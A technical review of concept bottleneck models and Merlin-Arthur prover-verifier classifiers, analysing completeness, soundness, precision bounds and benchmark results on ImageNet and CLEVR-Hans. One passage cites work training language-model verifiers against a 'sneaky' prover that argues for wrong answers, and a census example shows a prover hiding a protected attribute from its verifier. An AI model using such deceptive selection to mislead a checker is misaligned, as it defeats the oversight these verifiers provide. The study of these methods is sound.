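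Automatically labelled concepts don't always fail in this way. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* used stored concept labels to simulate moderate corrections to the concept scores on ImageNet, which raised accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. The corrections fixed 41.08% of the wrong predictions and made 2.67% of the right ones wrong. A control that shuffled which labels went with which scores indicated that the gain depended on matching each concept to the right score.

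### What people do with editable concepts

Bogani and colleagues tested real users in two studies with 705 participants in total. One group of participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another told two sparrow species apart. The model used six concepts, and its label was right for eight of the ten items each person saw. Figures are the participants' accuracies in percent:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
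|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

Editable concepts helped compared with no support, but their advantage over the label alone was not statistically significant in either study. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. In the sparrow study, those who did edit reached 86% accuracy, significantly above the 79% with labels only. These people may have been more motivated, although leaving out the non-editors made no such difference in the email study.

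People mostly edited the right concepts, but they missed far more errors than a simulated corrector. They changed 33% of wrongly detected sparrow concepts and 5% of correctly detected ones, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. Even for the sparrows, if one detection in ten were wrong, people editing at these rates would change more correctly detected concepts than wrongly detected ones, though some edits may have been experiments. The email concepts, such as "operational tone", were harder to judge. Two of the researchers agreed on only 74% of the email concept labels, compared with 90% for the sparrows, for which they had chosen photographs that showed every concept clearly.

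Correcting a model's concepts may not make experts more accurate. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 dermatology clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with a CBM. The seven who edited concepts were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not. Their edits often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's label, which suggests that the model's label predictor weighted the concepts differently than the clinicians did. In a larger study of blackjack players, people who edited an inaccurate model's concepts tended to do better, but the overall benefit of editing was not significant.

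Bogani and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence, trust and the number of edits, but not time. Participants classifying sparrows made about one edit per photograph. This count understates their effort, because they also had to look at the concepts they left unchanged. Some simulations instead assign a cost to obtaining each concept. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses expert advice to set the cost of a chest x-ray concept at 1, 3 or 10 units, depending on its difficulty.

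Choosing the right concept to check saves effort but is not easy. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), letting a linear model choose did worse than choosing at random, while a model built from decision trees did much better. Choosing also takes computation. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that a selection rule that had looked strong became less attractive when getting human answers took little time compared with running the model.

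### The break-even condition

Let r be the share of a CBM's wrong predictions that corrections fix, and b the share of its right predictions that they spoil. The corrected CBM beats a reference model that nobody can correct when

$$(1 - A_{\text{CBM}})\,r - A_{\text{CBM}}\,b > A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{CBM}}$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy gap. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model had a gap of 2.4 points and an error of 19.9%, so corrections had to fix about 12% of its errors to close the gap, assuming they turned no correct predictions into wrong ones. The independent model had a gap of 6.5 points and an error of 24.0%, so corrections had to fix about 27% of its errors.

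This condition compares a person and a CBM with a reference model working alone. If a person has to make the final decision anyway, the fair comparison is with the same person using the reference model, since people can overrule a label even when they can't edit concepts. In the sparrow study, participants who saw only labels were 85% accurate when the model was right, and their overall accuracy of 79% implies about 55% when it was wrong. If they responded to a better model's labels the same way, that model would need to be about 93% accurate for them to reach the 83% of participants who could edit concepts. A model that may decide alone needs only to exceed 83%. The CBM was right on 80% of the items, so editing concepts could make up for an accuracy gap of about 13 points if a person must decide, but only 3 if the reference model may decide alone. These figures are rough because the 4-point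 difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Time adds a further condition. If avoiding one error is worth v, checking one concept costs t, and the person checks n concepts per input on average, corrections pay off when

$$v\,(A_{\text{corrected}} - A_{\text{ref}}) > t\,n$$

On the robot pictures, the concept bottleneck model is about 3.8 percentage points more accurate than the end-to-end network when a perfect corrector checks at most one concept per picture, or at most 26 checks per avoided error. Letting the corrector check all seven concepts raises the lead to only 4.0 points and the maximum to 175 checks per avoided error.

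Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar limit in a second benchmark, where a CBM checks Sudoku boards against 27 rules and passes uncertain boards to a person. They set a target of 99% accuracy and made the digits hard to read. The CBM could settle 70.6% of all boards when the person checked up to three rules on each uncertain board, and 88.5% when the person could check every rule. After subtracting the share of rules the person had checked, the work saved was 66.6% in both cases.

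## Completeness and soundness in prover-verifier classifiers

A nonlinear head can use combinations of concepts that a linear one misses, but people can't follow an explanation made up of thousands of concept scores. One remedy is to give the head only a few concepts per image, chosen by a second network. The second network sees all the scores, so its choice of concepts can itself reveal the label. Prover-verifier classifiers therefore add a third network during training to exploit such signals.

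### From interactive proofs to trained verifiers

Prover-verifier classifiers are based on interactive proofs in complexity theory. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that the answer to a question is "yes". The verifier has little computing power and no reason to trust the prover, but it can check proofs it could not have found. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states the two standard requirements. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the true answer is "yes". It is sound if no prover can convince it when the true answer is "no".

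They turned this into a game between two neural networks. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover for "yes" answers, correct or not. In one test, the input was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue cells containing a plus sign, and the question was whether the plus had a particular colour. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, so the prover sent it a location. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to deceive it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. A verifier trained with a prover that only ever helped accepted every false claim. (Their table gives this second verifier a recall of one and a precision of zero, which is impossible. The caption calls the same figure specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which makes sense.)

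Whether the verifier ends up complete and sound depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information to answer correctly. If the verifier commits first, before anyone sees the particular input, every equilibrium gives a complete and sound verifier, provided that one exists. If both commit at once, they can get stuck in a bad equilibrium, such as one where the verifier ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation, which aims at the equilibria of this simultaneous game. They could not assume that a stable result was sound, so they attacked the frozen verifier.

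Others have since applied the game to text written by language models. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains a verifier against a "sneaky" prover that argues for wrong solutions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates solving a problem from writing a solution that the verifier can check.

### Why a helpful prover is not enough

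Research on text classification had already shown how a helpful prover can go wrong. In selective rationalization, a generator picks a few words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) pointed out that the generator could pick the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. The predictor would be right every time, but the words would explain nothing. Picking a comma for one class and a full stop for the other would also work. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) adds a selector that picks words to support the wrong class. This selector can also pick commas, so a comma no longer identifies the class.

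Misleading patterns can arise even when the generator selects text without regard to the label. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) had such a generator pick 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, barely above chance, which suggests that they contained little evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised some of its training data. The second had not been trained on fragments, which may partly explain its low accuracy. The safest conclusion is that high training accuracy is poor evidence that the selected words matter.

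*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Suppose there are 100 of each, every picture shows both sea and sky, and the prover may pass on one feature. It passes on "sea" for every boat and "sky" for every island. The verifier learns to answer "boat" when it receives "sea" and "island" when it receives "sky", and it is always right. But the sea is no evidence of a boat, because all 200 pictures show it. The information about the class comes entirely from the prover's choice of feature. Such a code can arise without being designed, because training both networks for accuracy rewards it as much as real evidence.

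### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The Merlin-Arthur classifier, named after a type of interactive proof, uses three networks or search procedures. Merlin selects features of the input that help identify its true class. Morgana selects features of the same input that suggest a wrong class. Arthur, the verifier, receives one selection with no indication of its source and outputs either a class or "don't know".

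Morgana breaks the boat-and-island code by sending "sky" from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". Arthur can prevent this by answering "don't know" to both "sea" and "sky", but then Merlin cannot use them either. Merlin does better to send a feature that only boats have, such as a hull. Morgana can select only features that are in the picture, so it can never send a hull from a picture of an island.

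Let S be Merlin's selection from an input with label y, let Ŝ be Morgana's, let A be Arthur's answer, and let ⊥ stand for "don't know". Then

$$\text{completeness} = P\big[A(S) = y\big] \qquad \text{soundness} = P\big[A(\hat{S}) \in \{y, \bot\}\big]$$

Completeness is the accuracy of the model in normal use. Soundness is the share of inputs on which Morgana fails to get a wrong class out of Arthur. If every boat has a hull and every island has a palm tree, some possible rules for Arthur give these results:

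| Arthur's rule | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| "Boat" for sea, "island" for sky | 100% | 0% |
| "Boat" for sea, otherwise "don't know" | 50% | 50% |
| Always "don't know" | 0% | 100% |
| "Boat" for a hull, "island" for a palm tree, otherwise "don't know" | 100% | 100% |

The third rule is perfectly sound but useless, so a soundness figure means little without the same model's completeness. In this example, completeness and soundness add up to 100% for any rule that uses only sea and sky, and only real evidence can raise the total.

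Soundness also limits how often Arthur can be wrong in normal use, because Morgana could copy Merlin. Suppose that with Merlin's selections, Arthur is right on 70% of images, answers "don't know" on 10% and names a wrong class on 20%. The best possible Morgana would fool Arthur on at least that 20%, so the true soundness is at most 80%. If soundness measured with a trained Morgana were 99%, she must have missed misleading selections that Merlin made by accident. Any measured soundness is an upper limit on the true soundness, since a better Morgana could only lower it.

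*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) suggests that regulators could require commercial classifiers to have high completeness and soundness, and have an auditor try to fool Arthur. Anyone with test data can estimate both. Wäldchen and colleagues add that the auditor's Morgana must be as computationally powerful as the company's Merlin.

They also tested whether the game can reveal the hidden basis of a model's decisions. Using US census records, they imagined an employer who wants to hire only men without showing it. Merlin could show Arthur one attribute per person and was penalised for showing "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin showed "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and Arthur recognised the sex from the choice. With Morgana and the same penalty, Merlin went back to showing "sex". A higher penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45%.

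### The Neural Concept Verifier

The original Merlin-Arthur classifier selects pixels, which is hard to optimise for large images and gives blurry explanations. Turan and colleagues play the game over concept scores instead, in a model called the Neural Concept Verifier:

1. A frozen concept extractor turns the image into a vector c of concept scores. For photographs, these are CLIP similarities to 10,000 phrases.
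2. Merlin and Morgana each read the whole vector and assign every concept a number. The m concepts with the largest numbers, ignoring signs, get a 1 in the mask and the rest get a 0. The mask size m is 32 for photographs and 12 for CLEVR-Hans.
3. Arthur receives c multiplied by one of the masks, so every unselected score becomes zero. It outputs a probability for each class and for "don't know".

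Merlin and Arthur together form the head of a CBM. Merlin is not given the label, so it has to infer the likely class from all 10,000 scores before it can choose concepts that support that class. Much of the classification may therefore happen inside Merlin, where a user cannot follow it. The game is meant to ensure that the 32 selected concepts are still good evidence.

Write p_y for the probability that Arthur gives the true class and p_⊥ for the probability of "don't know". The losses on Merlin's and Morgana's selections are

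$$L_{\text{Merlin}} = -\log p_y \qquad L_{\text{Morgana}} = -\log(p_y + p_\bot)$$

(Turan and colleagues write the second loss in a longer form that simplifies to this one.) If Morgana's selection leads Arthur to give 20% to the true class, 70% to "don't know" and 10% to wrong classes, the second loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. Arthur's own loss combines the two:

$$L_{\text{Arthur}} = (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{Merlin}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{Morgana}}$$

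At γ = 0, Arthur ignores Morgana. At γ = 1, Arthur could reach zero loss by always answering "don't know". For values in between, suppose Merlin sends "sea" for boats and Morgana sends it for equally many islands. Arthur's loss is then lowest when it gives "boat" a probability of 1 − γ and "don't know" a probability of γ. With γ at 0.1, Arthur still answers "boat" with 90% confidence, so Morgana still fools Arthur. But using "sea" as a code for "boat" now gives Arthur a loss of 0.33 per example, while a hull would give almost none, so training favours hulls in pictures that have them. If a picture contains no real evidence, Arthur still answers from the code when γ is below 0.5. Turan and colleagues use values up to 0.5, and Wäldchen and colleagues chose values above 0.5.

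Arthur first learns to classify from the complete concept vector. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. **Update the provers.** Arthur stays fixed while Merlin changes to lower its loss and Morgana changes to raise the other one. Gradients cannot pass through a choice of the top m concepts, so the provers multiply every score by a graded weight instead.
2. **Update Arthur.** The provers now apply masks of ones and zeros, and Arthur changes to lower its combined loss.

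Morgana thus trains with graded weights, but the soundness test uses binary masks. If its training does not fully carry over to these masks, the test will overstate Arthur's soundness. Turan and colleagues leave more stable training on binary masks to future work.

Morgana plays no part at inference, when a user receives only Merlin's concepts and Arthur's answer. Soundness therefore describes the model's behaviour across a test set but does not certify any single prediction.

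### A lower bound on precision

Completeness and soundness are useful partly because they say something about a quantity that is harder to measure. Take an image and Merlin's selection from it. The precision of the selection is the share of images containing the same selection that also have the same label. In the boat example, "sea" has a precision of 0.5 and "hull" has a precision of 1. Let Pr(M) be the average precision of Merlin's selections. For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

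$$\Pr(M) \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{r}{1 + r/B} \qquad \text{where} \quad r = \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s}{\alpha\,(1-\varepsilon_c)}$$

The constants are:

- **ε_c**, the completeness error: the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, in whichever class is worse.
- **ε_s**, the soundness error: the share on which Morgana gets a wrong class from Arthur, again in the worse class.
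- **B**, the class imbalance: the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, so 1 for balanced classes.
- **κ**, the asymmetric feature correlation: how much more a set of features can be crowded into a few inputs of one class than of the other.
- **α**, Morgana's relative success rate: how often Morgana succeeds on inputs of the wrong class that contain a feature Merlin could use, divided by how often Merlin succeeds on such inputs of the right class.

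For balanced classes, the proof starts with the set of all features that Merlin successfully uses for boats. At least a share 1 − ε_c of boats contain one of these features. An island that contains one gives Morgana a chance to fool Arthur, and since she rarely does, few islands can contain one unless she is bad at finding them. The share of islands that contain one is therefore at most ε_s / (α(1 − ε_c)) times the share of boats that do. This limit applies to the set as a whole, and multiplying it by κ gives r, the limit for the average individual feature. By Bayes' rule, a picture with such a feature is an island with probability at most r/(1 + r). The proof also assumes the worst about the boats on which Merlin fails, which subtracts another ε_c and gives the bound above with B = 1.

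Precision in turn gives a lower bound on the information that a selection carries about the class, which is at most 1 bit for two balanced classes. With a completeness error of 0.05 and a soundness error of 0.01, the results are:

| κ/α | Precision is at least | Information is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.45 bits |
| 32 | 0.70 | 0.12 bits |
| 78 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

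The same completeness and soundness can therefore guarantee strong evidence or none, depending on κ/α.

For more than two classes, Turan and colleagues apply the bound to each class against all the others, which weakens it considerably. With 1,000 equally common classes, a selection that carries no information has an average precision of 0.998, because two random images nearly always both belong to "the others". The bound on information rises above zero only when the guaranteed precision exceeds 0.999, which requires a completeness error below 0.001. Turan and colleagues treat the bound as motivation and do not calculate it for their experiments.

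### Why κ and α are usually unknown

Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ with a dataset of 14 pictures. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fish, plus one picture of six fruits. The second class has six pictures that each show one of those fruits, plus one picture of all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Arthur misclassifies only the two pictures with six objects, which are also the only ones where Morgana can fool it. Completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or 86%.

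Yet each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 0.5. Ignoring κ would give a lower bound of 0.71, which is higher than the actual precision. With the true κ of 6, the bound is 0.36. With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six of each, completeness and soundness would both rise to 99%, but precision would still be 0.5.

Calculating κ requires finding the worst case among all possible sets of features, in the whole population of images and not only in the test set. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of possible features in one input. Turan and colleagues conclude that κ is at most the number of active concepts, for example under top-m selection. With m = 32, that would justify the 0.70 in the table. But a feature in their model is a whole set of selected concepts, and there are about 4 × 10⁹² ways to choose 32 concepts from 10,000. Wäldchen and colleagues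 also give an example where κ far exceeds the mask size. One class contains every image with exactly m red pixels, and the other contains a single all-red image. With ten pixels and m = 5, κ is 252. Nothing suggests that real photographs are this extreme, but the example shows that a mask size of 32 does not limit κ to 32.

A low α means that misleading selections exist but Morgana cannot find them. In another example, images in one class have only k nonzero pixels, whose values always add up to the same number. Each has a partner in the other class that contains the same k pixels and many more. Merlin shows Arthur the k pixels, and Arthur checks the sum. These pixels appear equally often in both classes, so they are not evidence for either class. To fool Arthur, Morgana would have to find pixels with the right sum among many others, which is the subset-sum problem and can take impractically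 long. Measured soundness would be high only because Morgana's task is much harder than Merlin's.

Measuring α requires knowing which images contain a selection that Morgana could have used. Finding all of them requires a search that never misses one, and such a search would itself be a perfect Morgana. Turan and colleagues did not measure α. They gave Merlin and Morgana the same architecture as a sign that α is not tiny, but networks with the same architecture may not be equally successful at different tasks.

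Short concept lists avoid half of this problem. If a knee x-ray model with ten findings showed Arthur three of them, each patient would have only 120 possible selections. Morgana could try them all, so the soundness measured on the test data would be exact and α would be at least 1. κ would still be unknown, but precision could often be measured directly because there are so few selections.

Wäldchen and colleagues measured precision directly on two pairs of handwritten digits, where the same small groups of pixels recur across images. One selection from a "4" appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. Precision always stayed above the bound, which they take as evidence that κ and α cause little trouble there. Results on two pairs of digits are weak evidence about photographs. The direct check is not possible with CLIP scores, because two photographs almost never have exactly the same scores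 on 32 concepts. Each selection would match only the image it came from, so its precision would look perfect.

### Robustness, calibration, causes and leakage

Turan and colleagues label their soundness results "robustness", which could be confused with robustness to altered pixels. An attacker who alters pixels slightly can change any concept score, whereas Morgana only chooses which scores Arthur sees, without changing them or the image. A model can therefore be perfectly sound and still fail when someone adds faint noise to a photograph. Wäldchen and colleagues do see a parallel, because neither hiding part of an object nor changing it invisibly should turn it into something else.

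Soundness is also different from calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence. Soundness depends only on which answers Arthur gives to Morgana's selections, not on how confident he is. If Arthur answers "crow" with 99% confidence on Merlin's selections but is right about only 90% of them, he is badly calibrated, even if Morgana never fools him.

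High soundness does not show that the selected concepts cause the label or would predict it elsewhere. If every boat picture in the data shows water and no island picture does, "water" is perfect evidence for "boat" in that dataset, and Morgana has no counterexample to send. In the census experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues had removed "marital status" and "relationship", which are closely related to sex. When they put them back, Merlin could hide "sex" under the high penalty and still reach 71% accuracy, mostly by showing "relationship". This is consistent with the theory, because "relationship" is informative about sex, but someone still has to decide whether an employer may use it.

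For a CBM, the most important gap is leakage. Suppose again that the encoder scores "black feathers" at 0.91 for every crow and 0.93 for every raven. Merlin sends that one score, and Arthur tells the species apart by the second decimal place. Morgana can hide scores but cannot change them, so it cannot make a crow look like a raven. Completeness and soundness are both 100%, and even the precision is 1, since no crow scores 0.93. Rounding the scores to yes or no before the game would expose the leakage. "Black feathers" would then be the same for both species, and Morgana could send it for a crow whenever Arthur took it as proof of a raven.

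## The ImageNet comparison and the value of soundness

ImageNet is the largest dataset on which Turan and colleagues tested the Neural Concept Verifier, and the only one of five where a linear CBM beat it. Both models score images with CLIP on the same kind of vocabulary, 10,000 common phrases from web captions. The verifier classifies each image from the 32 concepts that Merlin selects. The CBMs use concept scores from a method called SpLiCE, which also keeps only a few concepts per image. All figures are in percent, and for the two verifiers accuracy means completeness:

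| Model | Classifies from | Accuracy | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | the whole image | 76.01 | not applicable |
| Nonlinear CBM | SpLiCE scores | 69.02 | not measured |
| Linear CBM | SpLiCE scores | 68.59 | not measured |
| Neural Concept Verifier | 32 CLIP similarities | 67.04 | 99.94 |
| Pixel-based verifier | 1,000 pixels | 35.06 | 99.65 |

The verifier is 1.55 points less accurate than the linear CBM, which means 155 more errors per 10,000 images. This gap is too large to be due to chance, since both accuracies are averages over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points for the verifier and 0.01 for the linear CBM.

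The pixel-based verifier is the original Merlin-Arthur classifier, which was not usable as a classifier despite its 99.65% soundness. Playing the same game over concepts nearly doubles the accuracy and takes about five hours of training on one GPU instead of three days.

On the other four datasets the verifier leads, sometimes by a lot:

| Dataset | Linear CBM | Verifier | Lead over linear CBM | Lead over nonlinear CBM | Verifier's soundness |
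|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 95.44 | 98.92 | 3.48 | 0.79 | 100.00 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 89.12 | 97.89 | 8.77 | 0.06 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.42 | 83.32 | 7.90 | 4.03 | 99.99 |
| COCOLogic | 58.84 | 75.42 | 16.58 | 5.33 | 97.87 |
| ImageNet | 68.59 | 67.04 | −1.55 | −1.98 | 99.94 |

A nonlinear head without provers accounts for much of these leads, and for nearly all of the lead on CLEVR-Hans7. On ImageNet, a nonlinear head adds only 0.43 points, so the verifier had little to gain from having one.

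### Where the accuracy goes

Before the game begins, Arthur learns to classify from all 10,000 CLIP similarities. On ImageNet, Arthur reaches 77.07% at this stage, about a point above the ResNet-50. With Merlin's 32 concepts, accuracy is 67.04%, so ten points disappear once Arthur sees only a selection. Turan and colleagues repeated the experiment with other mask sizes:

| Concepts per image | Completeness, training images | Completeness, validation images | Soundness, validation images |
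|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.30 | 55.96 | 99.83 |
| 8 | 64.84 | 60.98 | 99.94 |
| 16 | 68.85 | 64.60 | 99.96 |
| 64 | 73.35 | 69.03 | 99.97 |

With 64 concepts, the verifier scores 0.44 points higher than the linear CBM and matches the nonlinear one. The ranking on ImageNet therefore depends on how many concepts the developer chooses to use. Soundness barely changes, so the drawback of a longer list is that it is harder for the reader to understand. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) cites a finding that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

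Overfitting explains only part of the ten-point gap. Even on its training images, the verifier with 64 concepts scores 73.35%, less than Arthur scores on unseen images with all the concepts.

Adversarial training does not explain the lost accuracy either. Turan and colleagues varied γ, the weight on Morgana's part of Arthur's loss function, from 0 to 0.5, and completeness stayed essentially the same. At γ = 0, Arthur ignores Morgana but still sees only what Merlin selects, so the lost accuracy must come mostly from that selection.

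The accuracy loss is larger on ImageNet than on the other datasets, probably because many of its classes are animal species or breeds, such as "red-breasted merganser", that no common one- or two-word phrase describes. A classifier then has to add up small differences across many loosely related concepts, and a short list leaves most of them out. On CIFAR-100, with 100 ordinary categories, restricting Arthur to 32 concepts lowers accuracy by only 2.64 points, from 85.96% to 83.32%. On the two CLEVR-Hans datasets, the restriction does not lower accuracy, and even with four of the 64 available features, Arthur reaches 97.69% and 96.71%, still better than the linear CBM.

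Short lists can also make training unstable. With eight concepts on CIFAR-100, completeness averaged 71.20% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 22.43 points. Nine runs near 78% and one below 10% would produce figures like these.

### The models differ in more than their heads

The linear CBM and the verifier do not receive the same concept scores. A CLIP similarity rates each phrase on its own, so "dog", "puppy" and "terrier" all score high for the same picture. SpLiCE instead looks for a short list of phrases whose text vectors, suitably weighted, add up to the image's vector. If the columns of C are the text vectors and z is the image vector, it solves

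$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j$$

and uses the weights w as concept scores. The penalty λ pushes most of them to zero. In the original SpLiCE experiments, penalties of about 0.2 to 0.3 left 5 to 20 concepts per image. Turan and colleagues used 0.2, so their linear CBM probably worked from fewer concepts per image than the verifier did, and was still more accurate.

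The number of concepts is therefore not the whole story. SpLiCE chooses its weights so that together they describe the image vector, and a linear head can take advantage of that. Take any linear probe with weights W. A head with weights WC computes

$$(WC)\,w = W\,(Cw)$$

which is the probe applied to the rebuilt image vector. Thirty-two separate similarities determine the image vector in at most 32 of its hundreds of dimensions. A fair test of the two classifiers would give them the same scores, for example by training a linear head on all 10,000 similarities or playing the prover-verifier game over SpLiCE weights. Turan and colleagues report neither. They do point out a practical advantage of their choice, which is that SpLiCE has to solve its optimisation problem again for every new image.

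Their description of the linear CBM also mentions a hidden layer of 512 units, which a linear head does not have. Presumably the sentence describes the nonlinear version. If not, the "linear" result needs to be rechecked.

The ResNet-50 is a weak baseline. Turan and colleagues used ready-made weights from the software library PyTorch, whose documentation lists an older set with 76.13% accuracy and a newer one with 80.86%. Their reported 76.01% is close to the older set's accuracy. The verifier trails that reported figure by 9.0 points and would trail the newer set by 13.8. It beats the smaller ResNet-18, for which they report 66.16%. None of these networks shares the verifier's backbone. Arthur's own 77.07% is the better reference because it starts from the same CLIP scores.

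Class names remain in the vocabulary, which helps both models. Turan and colleagues list the concepts that each model used most often for six ImageNet classes. For "candle", the verifier used "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". For "crate", it used "shipment", "logistics", "crate", "wood" and "cardboard". The linear CBM's lists are much the same, so the class names are unlikely to explain the 1.55-point difference. But they make both models hard to compare with CBMs that filter class names out. In the SpLiCE experiments, adding ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary raised zero-shot accuracy significantly.

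### An argument for giving up 1.55 points

Turan and colleagues present soundness as a benefit but do not say how much accuracy it is worth. Someone who wants to justify choosing the verifier on ImageNet needs something like this:

1. The verifier gives up 1.55 points of accuracy to be sound.
2. Almost no selection of 32 concepts can make the verifier name a wrong class.
3. The linear CBM is much easier to mislead.
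4. In the intended use, misleading selections do enough harm to outweigh 155 extra errors per 10,000 images.

The 1.55-point loss in accuracy comes from choosing the verifier's design over a linear CBM. Attributing it to soundness is a mistake, and one that counts against the verifier. Completeness hardly depends on γ, so removing Morgana would not recover the lost accuracy. Because soundness lowers accuracy very little within this design, anyone who has already decided to use Merlin and Arthur should certainly train them against Morgana.

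The best evidence for adversarial training comes from the same experiment. These are averages over three runs with γ = 0, next to the main results, and the COCOLogic figures give every class equal weight:

| Dataset | Soundness when Arthur ignores Morgana | Soundness in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 37.9 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet | 10.4 | 99.94 |
| COCOLogic | 51.8 | 97.87 |

Without the adversarial training, Morgana could make Arthur name a wrong class on about nine in ten ImageNet photographs, and this weakness did not show up in ordinary accuracy.

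The collapse has two possible causes, and the experiment does not separate them. Arthur and Merlin may have settled on a code, as in the boat-and-island example. But at γ = 0, Arthur is also not trained to answer "don't know", because only Morgana's part of the loss rewards that answer. A classifier that always names one of 1,000 classes will usually be wrong when Morgana picks 32 concepts to mislead it, whether or not it shares a code with Merlin.

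The option to abstain also matters in other settings. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks (2020)* studies attackers who can move an example through feature space in a limited set of directions. Any classifier that must always answer has at least one class where a random direction has a significant chance of success against most examples, but a classifier that may abstain can be secure against most such attacks. Some of the verifier's advantage over a CBM may therefore come from the option to abstain, which a CBM could also have.

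### Misleading shortcuts in CLEVR-Hans

Turan and colleagues offer a second reason to value the game, which is that it may stop a model from learning shortcuts. They trained on CLEVR-Hans pictures where a misleading attribute accompanies each class, replaced a small share of them with clean pictures, and tested on clean pictures only. Figures are test accuracies in percent:

| Clean training pictures | Dataset | Linear CBM | Nonlinear CBM | Verifier |
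|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | CLEVR-Hans3 | 90.54 | 95.04 | 94.21 |
| 1% | CLEVR-Hans3 | 91.03 | 94.84 | 97.11 |
| 5% | CLEVR-Hans3 | 93.34 | 96.13 | 98.88 |
| 20% | CLEVR-Hans3 | 93.46 | 98.09 | 98.82 |
| 0% | CLEVR-Hans7 | 85.27 | 90.69 | 92.23 |
| 1% | CLEVR-Hans7 | 85.41 | 92.65 | 94.68 |
| 5% | CLEVR-Hans7 | 86.37 | 95.19 | 96.24 |
| 20% | CLEVR-Hans7 | 87.21 | 97.00 | 97.74 |

In Turan and colleagues' results for CLEVR-Hans3 with no clean pictures, the nonlinear CBM's test accuracy is 0.83 points higher than the verifier's, although they write that the verifier has the highest test accuracy in every setting. In the same setting, the verifier's accuracy is 5.23 points lower on pictures without the shortcut than on pictures with it, the largest drop of the three models.

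The theory predicts this result, because Morgana has no counterexamples to send without clean pictures. With 105 clean pictures, or 1%, the verifier gains 2.90 points on CLEVR-Hans3, while the nonlinear CBM gains nothing.

This is the most encouraging evidence that the game improves ordinary predictions, but it does not show that Morgana is responsible. The verifier also classifies from 12 features instead of 64, and its joint training is in addition to Arthur's initial training. A run with γ = 0 on the same pictures would have shown whether Morgana is responsible. There is no comparable experiment on ImageNet.

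### How to attack a linear head exactly

The table gives no soundness for the linear CBM because Turan and colleagues did not measure it, so the missing value does not mean zero. Measuring it would not require training a Morgana, because a simple calculation finds the worst selection for a linear head.

Let c_j be the score of concept j, w_{yj} its weight for class y, and b_y a constant for that class. A mask μ has a 1 for each of the m concepts that the head may see and a 0 for the rest. The true class is y. For some other class y′, the difference between the two class sums is

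$$s_{y'} - s_y = (b_{y'} - b_y) + \sum_j \mu_j\, d_j \qquad \text{where} \quad d_j = c_j\,(w_{y'j} - w_{yj})$$

Each concept adds a fixed amount d_j to the difference between a wrong class's score and the true class's score, regardless of which other concepts the mask includes. The m concepts with the largest d_j therefore give the largest possible difference. The head makes a mistake when a wrong class scores higher than the true one, so an attacker sorts the contributions for each wrong class, adds up the top m, and checks whether the difference is above zero. If the difference is zero or less for every wrong class, no selection of m concepts can make the head misclassify that image. On ImageNet this requires about ten million contributions per image, which a modern GPU can compute easily.

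The cardinal from the first example had scores of 0.9 for red feathers, 0.2 for black feathers and 0.7 for a crest. With the same invented weights, the contributions are:

| Concept | Crow minus cardinal | Blue jay minus cardinal |
|---|---|---|
| Red feathers | −4.50 | −4.50 |
| Black feathers | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Crest | −1.75 | 0.35 |

When the head is limited to one concept and receives only black feathers, it classifies the cardinal as a crow. With a limit of two, black feathers and a crest lead it to predict a blue jay by 0.65 points. It classifies the cardinal correctly when it receives all the concepts.

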